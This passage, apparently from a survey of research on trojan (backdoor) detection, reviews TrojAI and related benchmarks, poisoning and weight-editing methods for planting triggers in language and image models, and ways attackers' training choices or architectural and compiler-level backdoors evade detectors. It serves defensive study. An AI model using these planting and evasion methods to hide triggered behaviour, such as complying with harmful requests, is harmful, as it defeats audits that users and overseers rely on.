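A reference model lets the defender examine what somebody changed instead of the whole model. Suppose an attacker downloads a public model, plants a trojan by fine-tuning it (training it further, usually on much less data), and uploads the result under a similar name. TrojAI's evaluators had this kind of attack in mind. The defender can download the same public model and subtract its weights from the suspect model's. Fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly, so the subtraction leaves little except the change. An honest developer's fine-tuning also leaves a difference, so the defender still has to tell a harmless change from a trojan.

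Huster and colleagues ran their detector with and without the subtraction. The subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in an object-detection round, from 0.97 to 0.99 in an image-classification round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round. It made no difference in two rounds with reinforcement-learning agents, whose training had started from random weights.

Subtracting the same reference weights from every model cannot by itself make clean and trojaned models linearly separable, because it shifts them all equally and a boundary between the two groups can shift with them. If a weight is 0.501 in a clean model and 0.504 in a trojaned one, subtracting a reference value of 0.500 from both leaves the gap at 0.003. Subtraction helped most when combined with normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by their standard deviation. After subtraction, normalisation puts lightly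 and heavily fine-tuned models on the same scale, so the classifier can compare the pattern of the changes rather than their size.

The comparison probably understates how much a shared origin helps. Even without the subtraction, the classifier was trained on labelled models that all came from one source, so it could learn what a normal weight in each position looks like. The networks in the Trojan Detection Challenge had no common source, because their training began from separate random starting points. The same kind of detector scored close to chance on two of the four sets of these networks, with 0.54 for handwritten digits and 0.44 for traffic signs, and scored 0.71 and 1.00 on the other two.

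Networks trained from scratch are hard to compare because their hidden units can come in any order. The unit that responds to a trigger might be seventh in one network and two-hundredth in another. Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each layer by value before comparing networks, which raised the two lowest scores to 0.87 and 0.90. Training from scratch therefore hides much of the signal from a simple detector, but a defender with enough labelled models can recover a good deal of it.

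Reese and colleagues trained TrojAI's models from scratch wherever possible because this made the problem harder and, in their view, more realistic. Networks that start from different random weights end up with very different weights, while repeated fine-tuning of one source gives near-copies, and a detector can check how each copy differs from the source for anything odd. Training even the smaller language models from scratch would have taken too much computing power, so the evaluators fine-tuned all the language models instead.

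It is less clear how often TrojAI managed to train models from scratch. Reese and colleagues place the object-detection rounds among the first to use pretrained models. Huster and colleagues write that in most rounds, all models of a given architecture, including the older text models, came from a common reference. They may disagree partly because they were considering different rounds. Huster and colleagues tested their detector on rounds from 2022 and 2023, whereas the evaluators trained the small image classifiers of the early rounds from scratch.

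Testing on fine-tuned models makes weight analysis look better than it would be for a buyer whose supplier trained a model privately, because that buyer has no original model to compare against. A buyer checking a modified copy of a known public model could realistically have the original. Trigger inversion, by contrast, worked better on models trained from scratch.

### Trojans in the architecture

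An attacker can also hide a trojan in the network's architecture instead of its weights, for example by adding a side branch that overrides the main path when the input contains a pattern such as a checkerboard. TrojAI left these trojans out. Reese and colleagues argue that a buyer can find them by inspecting the network's definition, because well-known published architectures are so common that any departure from them would need a justification.

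This exclusion keeps the signature-based trojan of Goldwasser and colleagues out of the benchmark, because an attacker plants it by adding a component to the network. A buyer who requires a standard architecture and checks the delivered network against it should notice the extra component.

People often miss such additions when they inspect a network by eye. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) studies trojans made from common components such as activation functions and pooling layers. Professional reviewers in that study noticed the added part only 37% of the time, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute. Software that compared the network with its published design, operation by operation, should do much better, but automated architecture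 search produces new layouts that have no published design to compare with.

The definition can also be clean even though the model that runs contains a trojan. ImpNet, one of the attacks in the survey, works through the compiler, the program that translates a network's definition into instructions for a particular machine. During translation, the compromised compiler inserts the part that detects the trigger, and accuracy on clean inputs stays the same. Childress and colleagues write that a defender would have to reverse-engineer the compiled machine code to find the trigger. TrojAI's argument for leaving out architectural trojans therefore holds best for a buyer who knows what the architecture should be and inspects the version that will run.

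Architectural trojans also survive retraining. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) retrained trojaned networks from scratch on a different dataset. This removed trojans stored in the weights, but the architectural trojan still cut accuracy eightfold, to the level of random guessing, when the trigger was present. A defender who retrained a suspect architecture to obtain a clean reference model could therefore end up with a second trojaned model.

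It is uncertain whether attackers use these trojans. A scanner from the security company Protect AI has flagged some models on Hugging Face, a public model repository, as containing them. Childress and colleagues call these models suspicious rather than confirmed attacks, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the flagged branches. They also write that TrojAI's fifteenth round contained architectural trojans, but this appears to be a mistake. Reese and colleagues describe that round as a set of question-answering models and say the programme's trojans were hidden in the weights. Their closing chapter leaves a little doubt, because it lists "architectural modifications" among the manipulations the programme studied.

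### Whether the defender must know the objective

The benchmarks also narrow down what a trojan might do. In an image classifier, the trojan usually makes the model output a wrong class, so a detector can try each class in turn. If the trojan turns only one particular class into another, a model with N classes has N(N − 1) possibilities, which is 20 for five classes and 9,900 for a hundred. Searching them all can be slow, but the number is finite. Purdue's K-Arm method cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods by repeatedly searching the class that looks most promising instead of finishing each search in turn.

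A language model can do so many things that no complete list of them exists. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues consider only trojans that leave a model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, because a model that failed a normal audit would never go into use. They claim that defending against these trojans is impossible without knowing the attack objective, meaning what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger appears.

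They argue partly that ordinary models already contain many behaviours that resemble trojans. If a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. This works much like a trigger, but nobody minds it, and a defender who searched for arbitrary triggers would find many like it. They add that a well-made trojan leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for would find nothing. They therefore assume a defender who knows the objective and can read the weights but has no training data, since the attacker could have deleted the poisoned examples.

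The Spanish example is a serious problem for a defender who has a single model and can only search its behaviour. It is less serious for a defender with a reference model, because both models will answer in Spanish, so that behaviour won't show up as a difference between them. A trojan planted by fine-tuning will, because it appears in only one.

Even a well-made trojan that never shows in ordinary behaviour may leave traces in the weights or in the probabilities of unlikely outputs. Cryptographers have ruled out efficient detection from the weights only for particular kinds of network. BAIT finds hidden sentences without being given their wording, but it assumes that the target is a fixed text. Weight analysis doesn't use the trojan's objective directly, but it needs labelled models, whose makers had particular objectives in mind.

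Hughes and colleagues could reply that detectors like BAIT succeed because the trojans are crude. TrojAI's evaluators found fixed responses too easy to detect, and in later language models they planted trojans that made the model answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product. The wording varied with the question, so searching for one hidden sentence would work much less well. A defender who knew to look for advertising would have a better chance of detecting these trojans.

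But knowing the objective is not always enough. In the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, the detector fails even if it knows that the trigger reverses the classifier's answer. Hughes and colleagues also could not reliably find the trigger when they knew the objective, even though their trojaned models were easy to recognise as "weird".

A rough idea of the attacker's objective can still be very useful. SRI's detector for reinforcement-learning agents relies on the assumption that a trojaned agent will misjudge which situations are bad, for example by giving a high value to walking into lava. It measures how small changes in what the agent observes affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. The detector reached an AUC of 0.99 in one set of simulated worlds and, without tuning, 0.98 in another set with randomised layouts. Using it doesn't require knowing the trigger,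 but does require a correct assumption about the kind of harm the attacker wants. A buyer can make a similar assumption about a language model and check, for instance, for triggers that make it comply with harmful requests, but an attacker with a different aim could escape that check.

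## Simple triggers planted by poisoned data

Benchmark builders decide how the trojans get into the models and what the defender knows about them. TrojAI's builders poisoned the training data, and most of their trojans tied a fixed trigger to a fixed response. This method is easy and reliable, but it can leave traces that a more careful attacker would avoid.

### How poisoned data plants a trojan

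As in the stop-sign example, the attacker adds the trigger to copies of some training examples and labels them with the answer the attacker wants. In these copies, only the trigger predicts that answer, so the network reduces its error by learning to give it when the trigger is present. The clean examples keep their correct labels, so the network stays accurate on ordinary inputs.

Poisoning this simple may produce a network that gives the attacker's answer wherever the trigger appears. Reese and colleagues write that when a trojan was meant to affect only one kind of traffic sign, TrojAI's builders also pasted the polygon onto other signs and left those labels correct. If sign 2 with a red polygon is labelled "3" and sign 4 with the same polygon is still labelled "4", the network can fit both examples only by learning the combination of sign and polygon. Other triggers worked only in one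 colour or in one part of the image, and some models contained as many as four triggers.

An attacker can also poison data without falsifying any labels. For several malware classifiers, TrojAI's builders found which file features most influenced a clean classifier, set some of those features to chosen values in a portion of the harmless files, and kept the label "benign". A classifier trained on the poisoned data learned to treat those values as evidence that a file is harmless, so malware with the same values could pass. Some ways of choosing the values made the trojan harder to detect. On the Android malware models, the best existing detector they tried had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 when a method called Combined Greedy selected the triggers.

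Reinforcement-learning agents produce their own training data by acting in a simulated world, so the builders altered the reward. When the trigger was present, the agent was rewarded for walking into lava instead of reaching the goal.

The text triggers were words or short phrases inserted verbatim. Random words rarely activate a trojan by accident, but a reader may notice them. Common idioms blend in better, but they also activate the trojan in innocent conversations. For image classifiers, the builders used colour filters that tint a whole photograph as triggers, but they didn't try a text equivalent, such as a writing style.

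### The marks that poisoning leaves

Poisoned training data repeats a fixed trigger far more often than ordinary text does, so the language model learns to complete the trigger with unusual confidence. One of TrojAI's triggers was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a prompt ended in "mercury", the trojaned model always supplied the other two words. A defender who came across this completion would have the whole trigger. BAIT, the detector described earlier, exploits the same effect in the model's response by searching for suspiciously likely sentences.

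Poisoning can also cause the target behaviour without the trigger. BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark of trojans in language models, includes data for training a model to refuse requests that contain a trigger. According to *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), models trained on the original data often gave the trojan's refusal even when the trigger was absent. For its own experiments, the paper pairs each of 500 poisoned examples with the same request without the trigger, answered normally. It also adds harmful requests that contain the trigger, answered with the model's original safe refusal, because the trojan's refusal would otherwise replace it. Ordinary testing may expose a trojan trained without these corrections, so a detector that catches one may not have found anything well hidden.

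A team at Indiana University Bloomington, whose analysis Reese and colleagues include, tried to state mathematically what makes a trojan detectable. The team compares two probability distributions over inputs and answers. One describes the ordinary task, and the other describes the task that the trojaned model has in effect learned. Let d be the total variation distance between them, p the probability of a triggered input in the ordinary task, and q its probability in the trojaned task. Let Δ, between 0 and 1, measure how much the answers to triggered inputs differ. In this notation, whenever q is at least as large as p, the team's theorem becomes

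q − (1 − Δ)p ≤ d ≤ q.

If the trigger never occurs naturally, p is zero and the distance is exactly q. The distance is then 0.10 if triggered inputs make up 10% of the learned task, and 0.01 if they make up 1%. Sloppy training increases the distance if near-misses of the trigger also activate the trojan or if answers to ordinary inputs change by accident. An attacker who wanted a small distance would therefore poison little of the data, train the trigger precisely and prefer a trigger that ordinary inputs sometimes contain.

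The distance describes tasks, but a detector has to work with a network. The cryptographic trojans change a network's answers to triggered inputs, yet no efficient detector can tell its weights from those of a clean network. So the theorem explains why crude trojans are easy to find better than it measures how hard the others are to find.

### Planting a trojan without poisoned training

An attacker can edit a model's weights directly, without retraining. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats a module in the middle layers of a language model as a store that looks up a value for each key. The attacker runs a few prompts about a subject, records the internal activations that serve as the subject's key, and computes a value that makes the model give the desired answer. The attacker then uses a formula to change the module's weights so that the key retrieves the new value.

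BadEdit uses this technique to plant trojans with uncommon words as triggers. Reese and colleagues report that it required only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. In models of 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, it often achieved an ASR near 100% with negligible loss of performance on clean inputs.

Grimes and colleagues extended the idea to triggers that are concepts. In their work, a model might behave normally until the conversation turns to computer science, then comply with requests it would usually refuse. Many different sentences activate such a trojan, so there is no single trigger phrase for a search to recover. Attackers can also set weights by hand, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that some ways of doing this may be undetectable in the formal sense.

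Direct editing doesn't show the model thousands of repetitions of a phrase, so it may avoid the telltale completions that revealed the thermometer trigger. But a defender with the original model could subtract its weights and find a change confined to a few modules, which would look unlike ordinary fine-tuning. TrojAI's language-model rounds don't show how easy edited trojans are to detect, because the builders made all of those models by fine-tuning.

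### Admission rules favour strong trojans

Builders also choose which of their trojaned models to use. In the April 2024 language-model round, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, a trojaned model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and each of its triggers had to achieve an ASR above 0.95. In an August 2023 question-answering round, models needed an F1 score above 0.75 on both clean and triggered questions. F1 measures from 0 to 1 how well a model's answer overlaps with the expected one. NIST used 360 models in that round and had 390 left over, some of them spares.

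A real attacker may accept a much lower success rate. If a trojan works 30% of the time and the attacker can present the trigger 1,000 times, about 300 attempts will succeed. Weak trojans also need fewer poisoned examples. Reese and colleagues suspected that the features defences use to identify trojaned models would be fainter in models with weak trojans, and they tested this on models that NIST had trained but left out of the two rounds.

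In the question-answering test, the trojaned models were still accurate on clean questions, but most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered ones and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 on these models and on the clean models from the original test set. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors with high original scores did not lose noticeably more AUC than the rest, so they had not simply specialised in strong trojans.

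The language-model test went differently. The evaluators took each team's best detector as of July 2024 and reported results for the four that had a perfect AUC on the original test set. They ran these on 12 models that had kept their general ability but in which no trigger reached an ASR of 0.95. The four detectors' results varied widely, and one fell to roughly random guessing.

Reese and colleagues don't explain why the two tests disagree. One untested explanation is that the detectors relied on different evidence. A method like BAIT needs the model to strongly favour one fixed sentence, so a trojan that produces its sentence less reliably may give a weaker signal. In the question-answering round, teams could use 120 training models to learn what traces trojans leave in the weights, and poisoned training might leave those traces even when the model only partly learns the behaviour.

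Part of the difference may come from how the evaluators set up and reported the tests. A median over many submissions can hide individual detectors that failed completely, whereas the language-model results are listed separately for each of four detectors. Twelve models are also too few to measure an AUC precisely. The cutoffs make the contrast more surprising, because the weak question-answering trojans really were weak, while a language-model trojan with an ASR of 0.94 would have counted as low. The tests show that a detector can still work when trojans are much weaker, but that a perfect score on strong trojans doesn't guarantee it will.

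### How hard the attacker trains

Two trojans with the same trigger and a similar ASR can still differ in how the attacker trained them. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested this with RoBERTa-base, a small language model that they fine-tuned to classify either the sentiment of film reviews or hate speech. Their triggers were a rare word, a natural-sounding sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They planted each in three ways:

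| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Once ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Once ASR reached 70% |

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. One TrojAI round for text models used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004 and poisoning rates from 1% to 10%. Both conservative settings are below those ranges, and the aggressive learning rate is just above its range.

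Yan and colleagues tested two trigger-inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier trained on weight statistics. On TrojAI's own sentiment models, PICCOLO detected 81% of the trojans, and the other two detectors each found 69%. The new experiment made 18 comparisons across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. In 12 of them, conservative and aggressive training both produced trojans that were harder to detect than those from moderate training. In the worst case, the weight classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

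Conservative and aggressive training defeat trigger inversion in different ways. The gradient search tries to lower the loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the target label. After conservative training, the gradient still leads towards the trigger, but the loss there is high (about 5.0 in the case Yan and colleagues examined, against 0.6 after moderate training), so the detector is unlikely to identify it as a trigger. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and almost nothing nearby, so the gradient does little to guide the search over a wide area around the trigger.

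The weight classifier failed on aggressively trained models because their weights had moved much further than those of any model in its training set. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models with other training settings to that set, which may be a fairly easy fix, but they did not test it. They also counted trojans caught at a fixed cutoff, so a classifier that caught none might still score some trojaned models as more suspicious than clean ones.

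TrojAI's results support the same conclusion. Reese and colleagues report that many of the programme's detectors were robust to changes in architecture and source data but extremely sensitive to learning rates and the number of passes through the data. An attacker can change these settings very easily. Someone planting a single trojan can train for 200 passes, but a benchmark builder who needs hundreds of models has good reason to stop earlier.

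### Looking for a known trigger inside the model

A trojan's internal signal also depends on how the attacker places the response in the training data. TrojAI's evaluators studied this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They used the first 40 of the 209 language models NIST trained for the April 2024 round, including some that the admission rules had excluded. For each trojan, they ran triggered and clean text through the model and recorded the last token's activations after each layer.

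The probe is a single direction, which the evaluators calculated by taking the average activations of the inputs that set off the trojan and subtracting those of the clean inputs. A new input's score is the dot product of its activations with that direction. To keep the probe from just detecting the trigger's last word, the evaluators built a second clean dataset that contained this word without the rest of the phrase. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.935 with either clean dataset. The signal usually levelled off after about the fourth layer.

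Nearly all the variation came from whether the poisoned data always placed the target response immediately after the trigger or at a random point later in the text. The best AUC averaged 0.998 for immediate responses and 0.865 for randomly placed ones. This makes sense because a model about to produce the response must already represent it at the trigger's last token, whereas a model that may produce it 30 tokens later doesn't have to.

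ASR seemed at first to matter almost as much, with a correlation of about 0.8 with the best probe score. When the evaluators separated the two placements, the correlation was 0.48 for immediate responses and −0.20 for random ones, so much of the apparent effect of strength came from placement. Comparing strong and weak trojans can therefore mislead if no one checks what else differs between them, and this applies to the tests on rejected models too.

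These AUCs measure how well a probe recognises triggered inputs. The evaluators needed the trigger to train the probe, so a buyer who doesn't know whether a model contains a trojan could not build such a probe.

The signal was much harder to find when TrojAI's evaluators left the trigger out of the training. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to separate a model's activations into many features. In a question-answering model whose trigger was "playfully", some features matched ideas such as quantity and relative time. The evaluators then compared the features active in text containing the trigger, the harmless word "talkative", or neither. They could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan, but they note that autoencoders are difficult to train and another attempt might succeed.

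### Side effects and trigger recovery

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests trigger recovery on larger and more recent language models. The researchers fine-tuned trojans into six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 trojaned models. Some triggers were fixed strings, such as the token "pls" or the phrase "the year is 2027". Others were names for Joe Biden, prompts written in Gen-Z slang, or any discussion of Elon Musk. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, usually 10%. The rest included the same prompts without the trigger, paired with normal answers.

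The table shows how often the strongest trojan of each kind worked, in per cent, followed by how often the same model showed the behaviour without the trigger.

| Target behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labelling harmful prompts "safe" | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
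| Answering in a very negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Disparaging one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Only 6 of these 24 trojans would pass a rule that required an ASR above 95%, and they are the strongest of their kind. The rule would remove every trojan in two of the four rows. Poisoning is evidently less dependable than TrojAI's finished rounds make it look.

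The trojaned models' accuracy on three standard tests stayed within a few points of matched models fine-tuned on clean data, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 points. Trojans that suppressed refusals lowered the score, while those that changed the model's tone raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for such shifts, but measuring one requires the score of a matched clean model, which they assume defenders don't have.

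Some trojans also respond to phrases similar to their trigger. One 8-billion-parameter model learned its trojan from phrases about Biden, yet "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated it up to 97% of the time. Such near-misses increase the distance in the Indiana team's theorem. They give a defender more chances to find the trojan by accident, although the defender would learn only the trigger's general topic.

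A more troublesome side effect was that many models became easy to jailbreak, so inputs unrelated to the trigger could also make them break their rules. To search for triggers, Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the target behaviour followed. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained to comply with harmful requests, the median random token succeeded 53% of the time. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of random tokens made it label a harmful prompt as safe. The real trigger may still rank first, but a defender has no reason to pick it out from the others.

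This search ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Hughes and colleagues made the search considerably easier by adding the real trigger to the list of candidates and inserting every candidate at the position used in training. Without that help, a defender would have to try the whole vocabulary at several positions. Phrases would be harder still to find, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases.

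Searching with gradients did not recover the trigger. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which assembles a string that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is", found strings that worked, but they were general jailbreaks unrelated to the planted trigger. A second version, which also pushed the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusal, found better jailbreaks but still did not find the trigger.

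To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly a refusal depends on the weights that normally produce it. Let B(θ, x) be the strength of the refusal signal for a model with weights θ and input x. They took the mixed second derivative ∂²B/∂θ∂x, which describes how a change to the input alters B's sensitivity to the weights, and used its largest singular value, σ₁. Each candidate token c then gets the ratio

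ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it.

A low ratio means the token has cut the refusal signal off from its usual weights. Planted triggers tended to have low ratios, while most jailbreak tokens lowered the refusal without disrupting that connection as much. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

In their earlier post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining this curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, against 0% for both gradient methods. The scan differs from those methods in how it finds candidates as well as how it scores them, because it tries strings from a list while they must construct one. The list may account for much of the improvement, since the simpler ranking in *ToxScreen* put the trigger first in half of its cases without using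 curvature.

Hughes and colleagues accept that models this damaged would probably fail an ordinary audit, but still regard the trojans as a useful minimum test because a defence that fails against simple trojans will probably fail against sophisticated ones. This argument is persuasive for triggers that no list of tokens can capture, such as a model's awareness of its situation. It is less clear for a single-token trigger in a carefully trained model. Such a model would have weaker side effects than a crudely poisoned one, so the tampering might be harder to notice, but it would also have fewer other jailbreak tokens, so the trigger might be easier to identify.

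Hughes and colleagues also tried to train trojans without the side effects, by penalising any change in the model's activations and outputs on clean inputs. Leaving out the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training ruined, the negative-tone trojans had an average ASR of about 68%, and the tone appeared only about 3% of the time without the trigger. The method mostly failed for trojans that suppress refusals, averaging about 9% ASR, compared with 39% for ordinary poisoning. It roughly doubled the computing power needed. An attacker can therefore avoid some of the side effects of poisoning, but how much this weakens the trojan depends on the target behaviour.

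### Model size and spare capacity

A network with many more weights than its task requires can learn a trojan without disturbing the weights it uses for that task. Reese and colleagues report that highly over-parameterised networks doing simple tasks offered the most opportunity to hide one. Spare capacity depends on the task as well as the number of weights, so a small image network that sorts five kinds of sign may have more of it than a much larger language model that must answer questions on every subject.

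If a trojan occupies a small, separate part of the network, deleting parts of the network might destroy it before general ability suffers. Hughes and colleagues tested this by deleting half of the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The average ASR of trojans that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half of the feed-forward layers instead reduced it to 7%. The models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU score. For negative-tone trojans, similar deletions reduced the ASR from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general ability. Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusal-suppressing trojans are localised and negative-tone trojans are not, but the difference between these reductions is modest.

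These benchmarks make it hard to isolate the effect of model size on detectability. In *ToxScreen*, some trojans worked much less well than others, with no consistent relation to size, so a search that fails on a large model may have failed because the trojan barely worked. The planting method also varied. Hughes and colleagues fully fine-tuned some of the smaller models, but this needed too much memory at 70 billion parameters, so they trained all the trojans of that size by low-rank adaptation, which updates a small set of added weights. TrojAI's larger models also differed from its smaller ones in task, trigger type and whether they were trained from scratch. A fair test would plant the same trojan by the same method in models of several sizes and adjust the training until the ASR matched.

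## Held-out models and known attack families

TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge both score detectors on models that contestants have never seen, which stops teams from memorising the answers. But the hidden models are made the same way as the public ones, and a real attacker can use a different method. An attacker with a copy of the detector can also keep changing the trojan until the detector no longer flags it.

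### Three tests

| Test | What is new to the detector | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe | The individual models | The detector will do about as well on more models from this recipe |
| New family | The kind of trigger, or the way the trojan was planted | The detector does not depend on whatever separates this family from the ones its builders used |
| Adaptive attacker | Trojans designed by someone who knows the detector | The detector withstood these attackers and the effort they made |

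The same-recipe test gives the firmest conclusion because the held-out models are a random sample of what the recipe produces. If a detector would catch 90% of a recipe's trojaned models in the long run, its catch rate on 144 new ones will usually be within five percentage points of that. This holds for any detector that was finished before anyone scored it on those models.

Success on a new attack family gives weaker grounds for generalising than success on held-out models from known families. Attackers do not choose their methods at random from the same list as benchmark builders, so we cannot use a detector's success on one unfamiliar family to estimate its chance of catching the next.

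A successful adaptive attack shows that the detector has a weakness others can use. A failed attack is less conclusive, because the detector may be strong or the attacker may have lacked skill, time or computing power.

### How far a detection rate can move

A simple inequality limits how much a detector's performance can change between two sets of models. Let P be the distribution of trojaned models in the benchmark, Q the distribution of trojaned models that a buyer will meet, and A the set of models that the detector flags. The detection rate is P(A) on the benchmark and Q(A) for the buyer. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest value of |P(S) − Q(S)| over all sets S of models. Since A is one of those sets,

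|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The same inequality holds for the false-alarm rate, with the two distributions of clean models in place of P and Q. AUC compares a random trojaned model with a random clean one, so it can change by at most the sum of the two distances.

The bound is useful when the buyer's models are mostly like the benchmark's. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) includes a lemma for this case. If a share λ of the buyer's trojans comes from a new family R and the rest from the benchmark's distribution P, the total variation distance between P and the buyer's mixture is λ · TV(P, R), which is at most λ. A detector that catches 95% of the benchmark's trojans must therefore catch at least 85% of the buyer's if 10% of them come from a new family.

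If every trojan the buyer meets belongs to a family that does not overlap the old families, the distance is 1. The inequality then holds for any detection rate from 0% to 100%, whatever the benchmark score was.

A new attack family can use a known trigger. In Yan and colleagues' experiments on hate-speech classifiers, one weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0% when only the training settings changed. A fall that large means the two sets of models barely overlapped, even though they had the same trigger, task and architecture.

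A detector can work on two trojan families whose weight distributions do not overlap, because it reduces each model to a score and its detection rate depends only on how those scores are distributed. The University of California San Diego method, for example, detects trojans by an unusually large row sum in the final layer. Models trojaned with red polygons and models trojaned with green ones might never have identical weights but still have similar row sums, in which case the detector would do equally well on both. Transfer therefore depends on whether the new trojans leave the trace that the detector uses. A few hundred networks are far too few to estimate a distribution over millions of weights, so researchers have to run the detector on the new family rather than predict transfer from the distance between families.

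### Good on the holdout set, poor on the next round

TrojAI's evaluators took the detectors submitted to three early image-classification rounds, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two. The models all classified images, so the detectors could at least accept them as input, which they could not have done with models from a different field.

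The evaluators measured success by cross-entropy loss. If a detector reports a probability p that a model is trojaned, the loss is −ln p for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. A detector that always reports 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a team needed a loss below 0.345 to beat a round. The table restates the evaluators' descriptions of the heat maps in a common form.

| Detectors built for | Team | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
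|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue | Good | Slight transfer | Poor |
| August 2020 | SRI | Good | Slight transfer | Slight transfer |
| December 2020 | UC San Diego | Poor | Good | Poor |
| December 2020 | SRI | A little better than UC San Diego | A little worse than UC San Diego | A little better than UC San Diego |
| December 2020 | Purdue | Good for several submissions | Good | Poor |
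| February 2021 | SRI | Poor | Poor | Good |
| February 2021 | Purdue | Good for some submissions | Fair | Good |

Detectors that did well on their own round often did badly on another, even though the same organisers ran both rounds only months apart and used the same kind of task.

The evaluators also checked for ordinary overfitting by comparing the losses of detectors from the February 2021 round on the training, test and holdout models. Several submissions did better on the training models than on the other two sets. Purdue's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the others. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the test and holdout models, and it beat the round. SRI's last submission improved in the same way.

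None of the detectors the evaluators examined did significantly better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams had evidently not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

These two findings are compatible because the test and holdout models in a round come from the same distribution, so a detector's scores on them differ only by chance. Similar scores on the two sets rule out one kind of cheating, deliberate or accidental, but don't show how the detector will do on models made with another recipe. For example, if the largest row sum in one round is above 5 in trojaned networks and below 5 in clean ones, a detector with a cutoff of 5 will do equally well on the test and holdout sets without having memorised anything. But if the networks in the next round have more classes and train for longer, the largest row sum may exceed 5 in all of them, and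 the detector would then call them all trojaned.

That example also suggests some caution in reading the table, because cross-entropy penalizes a badly placed cutoff as well as a bad ranking. A detector that gave every trojaned model a probability of 0.95 and every clean one 0.90 would rank them perfectly, for an AUC of 1, but its average loss would be about 1.18, much worse than guessing. Some of the poor transfer might disappear if someone reset the cutoff with a few labelled models from the new round, though a buyer with a single model couldn't do this.

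Purdue's submissions worked on a wider range of rounds as the programme went on, which the evaluators count as a success for one of TrojAI's aims. However, almost all of the good transfer in the table is from later detectors to earlier models. Purdue's February 2021 detectors did well on models from August 2020, whose recipe and labelled examples had been public for months, but no August or December detector in the table showed more than slight transfer to the February models. The teams were getting better at covering the trojan families they already knew. The three rounds are discouraging for a buyer who needs a detector that works on next year's trojans.

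It would help to know whether later detectors transferred better to newer models. The evaluators tried to run older detectors on the September 2022 image classifiers, but the older software could not load them.

Scores from later rounds give some indirect evidence, because the teams brought what they had learned to each new recipe. In the object-detection round of August 2022, detectors from ten teams met the evaluators' threshold for good performance. Only Purdue met it in the next object-detection round, in February 2023. Several detectors had a perfect AUC on the language models of April 2024, but those submitted for the instruction-following language models of October 2024 were below 0.6 when the evaluators analysed the round. A good result on one recipe was a poor guide to the next, although these comparisons are loose because the models, the number of examples and the time teams spent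 all changed between rounds.

### What the detectors were sensitive to

A second study examined which properties of models made detectors fail in the rounds. For each good detector, the evaluators trained a decision tree to predict from a model's recorded settings whether the detector would classify it correctly. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, to estimate how much each setting mattered. In most rounds they kept only detectors with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a loss under 0.5, and they used only models the teams had not received.

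Training settings affected detection more in some rounds than in others. In the August 2022 object-detection round, detectors classified 94% of models correctly when training had lasted fewer than four passes through the data and 75% when it had lasted longer. Architecture mattered more in some later rounds. In August 2023, detectors were right about 94% of models built on the compact text network MobileBERT, but only 74% of those built on TinyRoBERTa, another compact text network.

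The kind of trigger could matter a great deal too, even though every kind in a round also appeared in its public training set:

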